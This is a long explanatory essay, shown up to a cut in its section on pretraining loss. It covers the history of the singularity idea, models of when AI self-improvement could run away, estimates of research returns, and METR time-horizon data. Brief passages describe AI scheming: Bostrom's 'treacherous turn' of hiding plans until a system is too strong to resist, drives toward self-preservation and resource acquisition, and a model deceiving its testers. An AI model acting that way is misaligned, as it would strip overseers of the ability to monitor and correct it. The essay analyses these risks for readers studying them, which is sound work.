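# The race to self-improving AI: evidence on the risk, and how experts and the public judge it

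## What people mean by a race to the singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point past which artificial intelligence changes the world too fast for anyone to foresee what comes next. Most versions of the idea rest on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces AI, so each improvement helps to make the next. An intelligence explosion would occur if that process sped itself up and soon produced superintelligences, which are systems that greatly exceed the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

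For decades the subject belonged mainly to science fiction, popular books and internet forums, but companies now write about it as a practical matter. In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that their company was delegating a growing share of AI development to its own Claude models. They thought this trend, taken far enough, would lead to a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. They called this "not inevitable", but said it could come before most institutions were ready. Fortune (2026) reported the essay as a call for an industry-wide pause, from a company worth almost $1 trillion that was preparing to go public. A common explanation for why a company would warn about a technology and keep building it is that rivals will build it anyway, and this is most of what people mean by a race.

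### Where the idea came from

The statistician I. J. Good set out the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Suppose a machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better machine than people can. The better machine could design a better one still, and people would soon be far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later authors often leave out that condition when they quote Good, as the philosopher David Chalmers did in *The Singularity* (2010). The abstract of Good's paper begins with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

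Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the event its name in a 1983 magazine article. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which he presented at a NASA symposium, describes a point at which people must discard their models of the future because something smarter than people is driving progress. Vinge thought this might come from AI, computer networks, closer links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain. He also added competition to Good's argument and concluded that, because of it, nobody could stop the process.

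In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) argued that progress in all technology accelerates because each generation of tools helps build the next. He estimated that the rate of fundamental innovation was doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. He predicted that people would keep up with machines by merging with them.

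In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity grows without limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. Kurzweil's curve is exponential, so it gets very steep but, as he acknowledged, stays finite at every date. To reach infinity by some date, a quantity must double faster and faster. Chalmers quotes an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Suppose designers need two years to double the speed of computers, and AI systems become the designers. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. Those intervals add up to four years, at which point the formula gives infinite speed, though physical limits would stop the growth before then.

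In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom moved the discussion from speed to control. He asked what goals a superintelligent system would have and whether anyone could stop it from pursuing them. Miles Brundage's review, *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, picks out two of the book's claims. The first is that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. The second is that nearly any final goal gives a system reason to preserve itself, acquire resources and keep its goals from changing. Together, these claims imply that a very capable system with slightly wrong goals could cause a catastrophe without malice. Brundage considered the book by far the best work on the subject, but thought it hardly settled whether a rapid intelligence explosion would happen.

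Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted these authors into three schools: Kurzweil's accelerating change, Vinge's unpredictable future and Good's feedback loop. The mild versions of these views support one another, but the strong versions are incompatible. Nobody can consistently extend a smooth curve of progress to 2099 and also hold that the future beyond superhuman intelligence is unknowable, or that progress will jump above the curve once machines do the inventing. A steep exponential trend in AI is therefore not, by itself, evidence of an intelligence explosion.

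Predicted dates for advanced AI have a poor record. Chalmers reports that Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, Yudkowsky in 1996 expected a singularity by 2021 (an estimate he later disowned), Vinge gave a range of 2005 to 2030, and Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. The first two predictions have failed, which is a good reason to distrust such dates. Their failure is weaker evidence against the mechanism, which could be right on a later schedule.

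### Three claims under one name

Talk of self-improving AI mixes three claims. The weakest is that AI helps with AI research. A stronger one is that the gains compound, because better AI gives more help and so each gain makes the next come sooner. The strongest is that the process keeps going without people.

A video that Anthropic made for investors in November 2026 moves from assistance to autonomy and compounding. In the extracts transcribed by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown says that fitting the company's models to a new family of chips used to take dozens of engineers months, but that this year one of those models did it in three days with almost no human intervention. This is an impressive example of assistance. The video also describes "compute multipliers", discoveries that cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability.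 With a fourfold multiplier, training that used to take 100 units of computing takes 25. Anthropic expects Claude to find such multipliers "entirely by itself", so that their number grows faster and faster. That is a prediction of autonomy and compounding, and the chip example does not establish it.

Writers define "recursive self-improvement" differently, which makes it easy to slip from one meaning to another. Willison uses it for AI systems helping to train their successors, which has already happened, whereas Favaro and Clark reserve it for a system that does the whole job alone, which has not.

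Compilers, the programs that turn readable code into machine instructions, have helped people write better compilers for decades without setting off runaway improvement. Improvements may get harder to find as fast as the tools for finding them get better, and mathematical models of growth are meant to capture this balance. Brundage's review collects several doubts of this sort. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, suggested in 2015 that growing complexity might stall AI progress, which could also explain why whales, with bigger brains than ours, are not superintelligent. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that putting more money into a technology makes it progress faster. If extra effort makes so little difference, a large increase in research done by AI might also speed up progress less than expected.

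Compounding can happen without autonomy. Suppose AI did nine-tenths of the work of research instantly, while people did the last tenth at their old speed. Research would go ten times faster, but further improvements to the AI would not speed it up any more. Favaro and Clark describe a roughly similar future, in which gains keep compounding but people still set the research directions and judge the results. They also describe a future in which the trend stalls and today's systems just spread through the economy. They think a stall is unlikely because no capability they can measure has levelled off yet, though they also say that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing which problems matter.

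Published research offers little direct evidence of autonomous self-improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and classifies them by who or what checks the improvements. In some systems, a person reviews every change. In others, an automatic signal such as a test suite scores the changes, while people audit the outcome and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its own improvements with no human review. Nearly all the papers describe improvement against a fixed outside standard, with people still auditing. Results tend to get worse when a system has to judge itself, and language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. The survey acknowledges a large gap in its evidence, because the most advanced work happens inside companies and outsiders see only what those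 companies publish.

Autonomy arrives gradually. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's book, examines what Bostrom called the crossover, the point beyond which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from other people's work on it. People could still help a good deal after that point. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes feedback loops in software, chip design and chip production. The software loop would probably be the first to run without people, because training a new model takes much less time than building a factory. An explosion could therefore begin in software while chip-making still depended on human workers, or it could stall there for lack of chips.

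### What the race adds

A race is a competition in which developers or countries fear that slowing down will let a rival get ahead. This fear is enough to start a race, even if the rival isn't close or isn't trying to get ahead.

The race to build self-improving AI differs from competition between phone or car makers because a lead in AI could compound. If better AI speeds up AI research, a six-month lead grows, and whoever comes second may never catch up. If it doesn't, the lead stays at six months, and a developer that spends an extra season on testing loses some sales. Belief in an intelligence explosion therefore makes the race fiercer whether or not the belief is true. The economist Robin Hanson, another of the doubters in Brundage's review, thinks one project could hardly leave the rest of the world behind, because intelligence is a collection of many separate skills and no single improvement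 would raise them all.

The most direct effect of a race is to reduce the time for testing. Two companies might each want three more months to check a new model, and each would happily wait if the other did. But a company that waits alone gives up its lead, and the public still gets the rival's unchecked model, so neither waits. Vinge thought competition would also favour more dangerous designs, because safety rules strict enough to work would make a machine less able. He thought prohibition hopeless for the same reason, since a country that forbids such machines merely ensures that someone else gets them first. His argument describes the position of a company acting alone, but it goes too far in assuming that rivals can never make an agreement and check that the others are keeping it.

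A handful of frontier developers, the companies working at or near the highest capability reached so far, decide how much risk to take. If they choose badly, the harm falls on billions of people who never agreed to the risk and would receive only part of any benefit.

### What people are afraid of

Loss of control is the fear most closely tied to the singularity. Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which a system conceals its plans until it is too strong for anyone to resist. The system need not hate anyone to do this. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the underlying problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and people's ability to understand, monitor and interrupt them. A race tends to widen that gap, though this need not be disastrous if the safeguards started with enough margin. They also insist that evidence for one step towards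 catastrophe does not support the whole sequence. A model that deceives its testers is a bad sign, but anyone arguing that this will lead to human extinction still has to explain why every later attempt to intervene or recover would fail.

Misuse is a different fear, because the machine works exactly as its user intends. Favaro and Clark mention surveillance of whole populations and propaganda tailored to each individual, neither of which requires an intelligence explosion.

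Other people worry less about criminals than about whoever wins the race. If each advance in AI speeds up the next, a company or government with the best system could get so far ahead that no election or competitor could correct it. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison quotes, objected on these grounds to Anthropic using its strongest model for its own research while restricting rivals' use of it. Howard wants to open the technology up as widely as possible. Someone who fears misuse would consider that close to the worst option, so people who are all "worried about AI" may want opposite policies.

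Finally, change may come faster than institutions can adapt. In a small example from Favaro and Clark, one model found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks, and the hard part became repairing them fast enough. Courts, schools and legislatures work more slowly than software engineers. AI that only assists people could cause this kind of trouble, even without superintelligence.

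Some critics think the worst of these fears deserve little weight. *Don't worry about superintelligence*, a reply to Bostrom, accepts that the danger is not zero but argues that very improbable disasters should not delay the benefits people can expect from AI. That argument depends on how improbable the disasters are, and therefore on whose estimates one believes.

### Whose judgment, and of what

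No single profession has expertise on the whole question. Researchers at the leading companies know most about what AI can do now because they work with unreleased models and internal data, but their salaries and shares depend on AI. Academics in AI have less of a financial interest, but they see less of the newest work. Economists study how effort turns into progress and where bottlenecks form, which matters directly for whether AI progress would compound, though many have never trained a model. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions in past tournaments, bring a forecasting method but are mostly not AI specialists. They earned their record on questions that resolved within a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting intelligence explosions.

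"Experts say" can refer to the views of very different groups. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey that put the same questions to four groups: people from a conference on the philosophy of AI, people from conferences on human-level AI, members of a Greek professional association, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. The philosophy group leaned towards scepticism about easy progress, while the human-level AI group was committed to pursuing human-level AI. No group was chosen for its expertise in economics or forecasting. About two-thirds of the human-level AI group replied, compared with one in ten of the Greek association, so an average over all replies gives extra weight to enthusiasts for human-level AI.

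The wording of a survey matters as much as the choice of respondents. Müller and Bostrom avoided loaded terms such as "singularity" and asked about machines able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They told respondents to assume that such machines would exist and to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to existential catastrophe. Each answer is therefore a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of an outcome if the machines exist. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the machines will ever exist, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if they do, would put the overall chance of catastrophe from such machines at 10%.

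Opinion polls more often ask how concerned people are than how likely they think a catastrophe is, and one answer can't be inferred from the other. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 3% may be very concerned because everyone's life is at stake, while someone who puts it at 30% may feel calm because the danger seems decades away or beyond anyone's power to change. Concern can also come from things that aren't forecasts, such as resentment that a few companies are making the decision. So if the public turned out to be more concerned than the experts, that would not show that the public thought catastrophe more likely, or that people planned to do anything about it. Whether they act depends on salience, which is how high AI ranks among everything else they care about. A person who tells a pollster that AI is very worrying may still vote based on food prices if those matter more to them.

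## Theory: when would self-improvement run away?

Good's 1965 argument is still the core of the case for an intelligence explosion. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good took for granted that each new machine could design another in its turn. With that assumption and two more written in, the argument has five premises:

1. People can build a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
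2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine can design a better one.
3. The better machine can repeat the step, and so can its successors.
4. Each improvement makes the next one come sooner.
5. Nothing else that the work needs, such as computing power, runs short.

If all five hold, machine intelligence explodes and leaves people far behind. Good wrote down the first two and thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reply in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it might not, because improvements may get harder to find or the loop may run into a shortage. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) acknowledges that computer chips help to design better chips, and that loop, like the one in compilers, has never run away. Whether the AI loop would run away depends on how strong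 it is.

### A model of the feedback loop

Most work on this question adapts a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research produces technology. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed stock of chips can do with it, and let R be the amount of research effort. Then:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

The growth rate is a percentage, like interest, and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra research effort helps. It is at most 1, and usually less because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about a quarter, unless research effort rises to compensate.

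In this model, growth keeps slowing forever if the number of human researchers is fixed. This fits the history of most industries. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in fields from farming to semiconductors has required more and more research effort.

AI could change this because software that is twice as good lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. R then rises in proportion to A, so A can take its place in the equation (with a different constant):

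growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, the percentage growth rate of A increases as A rises. If λ is smaller than β, the rate falls. If they are equal, the rate stays constant.

Suppose the first doubling takes 6 months and λ−β is 0.2. The growth rate is then 2^0.2 = 1.15 times as high, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long, or 5.2 months. The one after takes 4.5 months, then 4.0, and so on. The times for infinitely many doublings add up to only 6 ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 46 months, at which point A reaches infinity in the formula. If λ−β is −0.2, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before (6 months, then 6.9, then 7.9), and A never reaches infinity.

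| Total improvement in A | λ−β = 0.2 | λ−β = 0 | λ−β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold | 23 months | 30 months | 40 months |
| About 1,000-fold | 35 months | 60 months | 121 months |
| About 1,000,000-fold | 43 months | 120 months | 605 months |

The accelerating and fading cases eventually differ enormously, but they are hard to tell apart early on. The first two doublings take about 11 months in the accelerating case and 13 months in the fading one, and nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish those with confidence. A year of data from an intelligence explosion might therefore look much like a year of data from a boom that was about to fade.

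Even the fading case would bring a 32-fold improvement in 40 months, which is a large change, especially if it began with systems already able to do AI research.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the threshold with an imaginary AI researcher who writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the pair need three months, and progress is slowing. If it takes three papers, they need six weeks, and progress is speeding up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but growth accelerates as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

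Researchers usually summarise this in the ratio r = λ/β, the number of times software doubles when the total research done on it doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

Ord cautions that if A measures efficiency, a rising A means more AI workers of the same ability. He calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as a lower limit on what might happen, since the AIs could also work on making themselves smarter.

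### Why the curve would stop short of infinity

No real quantity becomes infinite, and Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects AI capability to do so. People who use these models expect them to stop matching reality before the date when the predicted value becomes infinite.

Human population is a good precedent for growth that feeds on itself. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, list its doublings since the year 0, when there were about 200 million people. The first took 1,100 years, and the next four took 660, 140, 60 and 40. For most of that time, more people meant more ideas for growing food, which meant more people. A curve fitted to those dates would soon reach infinity, but population growth has slowed. They write that accelerating growth is always one part of an S-curve, which steepens and then flattens.

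Improvements to AI software on fixed chips must eventually level off, because a chip can do only so many calculations a second and there is presumably some best way to use them. Nobody knows how far off that limit is. Eth and Davidson see little reason to think it lies just above human level. Humans are probably just the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, and there is no obvious reason why the first should be close to the best possible.

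Ord's paper is mainly about a different obstacle, the time each round of self-improvement takes. He compares self-improvement to the howl that builds up when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume steps up about every tenth of a second, because the sound has to cross the gap each time. Similarly, an AI system has to finish its research and train its successor before the successor can start work, which can take months. The equation above leaves out these delays because it treats improvement as continuous.

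With the delays included, A can reach infinity by a given date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before it, so the time per round must shrink towards zero. If every round takes at least a week, for example, at most 52 fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the time per round could get arbitrarily close to zero.

This rules out a mathematical singularity but still allows a frightening amount of growth. A quantity that squares itself every round grows faster than any exponential, going from 2 to 65,536 in four rounds. Ord regards growth that is faster than exponential but always finite as the default result once a model includes the delays.

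In the worked example, the doubling time drops below a month at the fourteenth doubling, about 39 months in. If training a new model still takes a month, progress can keep accelerating only if each model is more than twice as good as the one before. But by then the software is already about 8,000 times better than at the start, so a limit that late would offer little reassurance.

### Estimates of r

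Nobody has yet observed AI doing all the research, so estimates of r come from years when people did it. Researchers divide the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort. For example, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both tripled each year, which gives an r of 1, exactly on the boundary.

Forethought reports similar calculations by the research group Epoch AI for several kinds of software. Epoch's central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its other central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

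These figures leave out AI's new abilities, and also the improvements made after a model's main training, which multiply the earlier gains. Each of these might double r, so Eth and Davidson raise their estimate to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical progress happened while computing power was growing fast, whereas their scenario holds it fixed. These adjustments are sensible, but they are judgments, and they move r by more than its distance from the threshold.

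From estimates like these, Davidson and colleagues put the chance at about 50% that improvements in software alone could sustain accelerating progress. They put it at 65% for better chip designs alone, partly because research on chips has historically given excellent returns. Between 2006 and 2022, the cost of computing halved about five times for each doubling of total research spending on AI chips, though Forethought warns that this may be an overestimate. For the production of chips by robots, they put the chance at 80%, since doubling the number of robots doubles how many they can build. With all three loops running together, they think acceleration is about 90% likely. They call the paper a rough research note, and the probabilities ignore regulation and anything else people might do to slow progress.

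*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), the source of the newest estimate, separates two factors that a single r combines. Efficiency is how much research a chip yields on tasks that AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. The benchmark model assumes that enough weak researchers can match a strong one. Tadepalli considers this implausible, since it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

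An explosion requires returns above 1 on both capability and efficiency. If only efficiency improves, a vast number of AI workers wait for people to do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but there aren't enough chips to do it all. Tadepalli estimates the return on capability at 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22, and the return on efficiency at 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49% of simulations that account for this uncertainty.

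How fast efficiency improves matters most in these simulations. An explosion occurs in 85% of simulations in the fastest-improving fifth and in none in the slowest fifth. Published estimates of this speed differ about tenfold.

The 49% is not the chance that an explosion will happen. Tadepalli's model counts only the computing that runs AI researchers, so it leaves out the possibility that experiments or training runs use up the supply, which would make an explosion less likely. It also holds the number of chips and human researchers constant, while companies are buying more chips and hiring more people, which makes an explosion more likely.

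Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether a self-sustaining acceleration has already begun. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. By their figures, doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises a new model's score by about 4.5 points. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself if a 4.5-point gain also doubles the amount of research done, or about 15% more research per point.

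To compare this with experience, they used a survey in which Anthropic's staff said AI made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no clear benefit. The fourfold figure, which they think is too high, works out to a gain of 9% per point. They conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough but was getting stronger. An average over a year or more is a poor guide to the effect of the latest point, which may have raised productivity much more than the first.

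These studies estimate that r is somewhere near 1, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because they rely on overlapping data about algorithms, much of it from Epoch. If AI can take over the research, a software explosion seems about as likely as not, and no estimate is precise enough to rule it in or out.

### From growth rates to dates

The loop starts only when AI can do most of the work, so knowing r isn't enough to predict when it will start. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, tries to predict that date. Tadepalli groups its model with Forethought's, as models that use a single measure of research effort.

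The group's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In mid-2026 the group published a simple method for estimating when this would arrive. It takes the multiple by which AI speeds up coding today, subtracts one so that "no help" counts as zero, and assumes that the remainder doubles at regular intervals. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, estimated that coders were working at twice their unaided speed, that the doubling time was 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would mean a twentyfold speed-up. With those figures, the remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

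The answer depends heavily on the initial speed-up. If it is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest believable figure, the same calculation gives almost nine doublings over 45 months.

The full model adds the feedback loop, in which AI that codes better speeds up research, and research improves the software. Better software and additional chips raise effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), which makes the next AI better at coding. The group runs the model many times with different inputs and uses the spread of results as a forecast. With one team member's inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. That team member found this overconfident and settled on 60% and 80%.

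The model's history supports such caution. An earlier version predicted a similar milestone for December 2028, but Eli Lifland, another member of the group, kept a personal estimate of 2030 because he suspected the model had unknown mistakes. He now thinks 2030 looks like the better estimate. Until the mid-2026 update, the model also left out the time needed to retrain an AI before it can benefit from new algorithms, the kind of delay Ord worries about. Including this delay made very fast explosions less likely.

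Kokotajlo is somewhat reassured that three methods gave him nearly the same date. They are based on coding speed, company revenue and the length of tasks that AI can complete. But he chose the inputs for all three, and the group concedes that its members may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. All the group's dates assume that AI develops as fast as the technology allows, with no government slowing it down.

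### Which premises the critics attack

**Ideas get harder to find.** The objection is that each improvement therefore does not make the next one come sooner. The growth model already accounts for this through β, so the objection defeats the argument only if β is greater than λ. The usual evidence comes from industries such as farming, where people did the research and a better product did not automatically produce more researchers. Better AI software, unlike better crops, supplies more AI workers.

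A stronger version of the argument is that growing computing power may have kept giving AI researchers new, easy discoveries to make at each scale. If the number of chips stopped growing, the easy discoveries could run out much sooner than the historical record suggests. Eth and Davidson accept that this might happen.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a related problem. Suppose that training a model has two necessary parts that cost the same, and AI is good at improving only one. Even if AI cut that part's cost to nothing, the total cost would fall by only half. Progress would speed up and then stall, and the spurt could easily be mistaken for the start of an explosion.

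**Experiments need scarce computing power.** This is a reason to doubt the premise that nothing else runs short, and it is probably the most serious objection to an explosion in software alone. AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

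In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated how much this matters using data from AI companies. In their figures, staff numbers grew about 2.3-fold a year, computing power 3.7-fold and software efficiency threefold. If computing accounts for two-thirds of the input to research, r is just below 1. But if the supply of AI researchers grows while the chips stay fixed, only the remaining third of the input increases, and r drops to about 0.3, low enough that self-improvement would clearly fizzle out.

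Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need. If somebody finds a way to train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, everyone with a laptop can run experiments of that size. Researchers can also learn a lot from small trials. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. A large staff of AI researchers could plan every experiment more carefully, catch bugs beforehand and stop a trial as soon as the answer was clear.

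The weakness of this reply is that some algorithms help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example where capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Raising algorithm quality to 1,000 then changes nothing unless training compute also increases. Studies of past progress do find that new algorithms tended to favour large scale, but this may be because companies expected to keep growing and looked for methods that would suit that growth.

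Data on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments remain inconclusive. Ho and Whitfill propose measuring this directly, for instance by giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they achieve. A few companies could run that test, so it is odd that so much of the argument rests on historical proxies.

The supply of chips need not stay fixed, because developers can spend the revenue from better AI on more chips. On a larger scale, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) finds that standard growth models predict explosive economic growth once AI can replace human labour, because the economy can then reinvest its output in more AI workers. So a shortage of computing might only delay an explosion, but waiting for new factories would give everyone else more time to react.

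**Intelligence depends on its environment.** The AI researcher François Chollet argued this in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion. He disputed the step from "designing machines is an intellectual activity" to "a more intelligent machine can design a better one". The cleverest person alive 20,000 years ago could not have designed a computer, because the tools, materials and accumulated knowledge did not exist. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) counts Chollet among the critics who expect basic constraints or diminishing returns to prevent an explosion.

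This is a good reason to doubt that a brilliant machine could cure diseases or transform industry by thought alone. The argument is weaker for AI research, where the environment is mostly code. An AI system can change a program, run it and see the result within minutes, and it starts with knowledge of most of what people have written about the subject.

If Chollet is right about everything except software, AI's abilities could explode in some fields but not others. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration across the board. They separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the economy, and show that progress in the narrow abilities can accelerate without faster progress in the broad ones. AI might advance quickly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but slowly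 in fields where answers are harder to check.

**Adoption is slow.** Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through society slowly, as earlier technologies did. This is an objection to an assumption that many people add to Good's, that a sudden jump in what AI can do would change everyone's life just as suddenly. It doesn't refute Good's argument, because none of his premises is about adoption.

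The record so far supports the objection. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

But AI can speed up its own development even if the only company using it is the one that builds it, and that company has strong reasons to adopt it quickly. Hospitals and law firms could take twenty years to reorganise, and this would slow the research only by leaving AI companies with less money for chips. Slow adoption also offers little protection against dangers that don't depend on it, such as a system that escapes control or a criminal who uses AI to hack into a bank.

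Politics may be a more effective brake. In the United States, local opposition stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Eth and Davidson imagine people holding progress at a roughly steady pace by putting up barriers when AI seems to be moving too fast and removing them when it seems too slow, much as governments tightened and loosened restrictions during the Covid pandemic. This would work only if people could see the acceleration in time, and in the worked example it is barely visible in the first year.

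## Measurement: is AI already speeding up AI research?

If AI is already speeding up AI research, AI should be improving faster than before, and AI's own work should be the reason. The measurements from 2026 are fairly good evidence that progress has sped up, but much weaker evidence about why.

### The length of task an AI can finish

The best-known measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of their successful attempts. It then gives each AI six tries at every task and fits a curve to the results, roughly:

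chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, and k controls how steeply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR estimated h at about 12 hours. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times in five, was only 1 hour 10 minutes, which corresponds to a k of about 0.6.

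A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish several times faster. It doesn't mean that the AI can replace an employee for a day and a half, because METR's tasks differ from most jobs. METR's testers start each task with no prior knowledge of the project, as a new hire would, and a computer can score the result. Most jobs depend on knowing the project and dealing with other people, and often no computer could score the outcome.

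*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth a year.

The best models then became too capable for the test to measure reliably. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it warned that its existing tasks could not give reliable figures above 16 hours. METR (2026) reported when it expanded the task set that it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the times for the longest tasks are mostly estimates.

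Outside statisticians have found the trend more robust than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

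Equal steps on the scale also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. This made some of the early growth easier, but the leading models had passed the easy range by 2025, so the effect can't explain the growth since then.

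It is harder to tell how far these results carry over to real work. METR reviewed AI agents' code changes that had passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests, and found that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them (METR, *Notes*). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from capability scores with data from OpenAI and Google on their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real ones and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a reason not to read the METR chart as a forecast of when AI will replace researchers. It is a weaker objection to METR itself, which expects horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work and had already found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

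In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results, and its full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to research next is probably more like these tasks than like fixing a bug.

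### Pretraining loss

Time horizons describe finished products, whereas pretraining loss describes the earlier stage when a language model learns to predict text. At each point in a document, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions.

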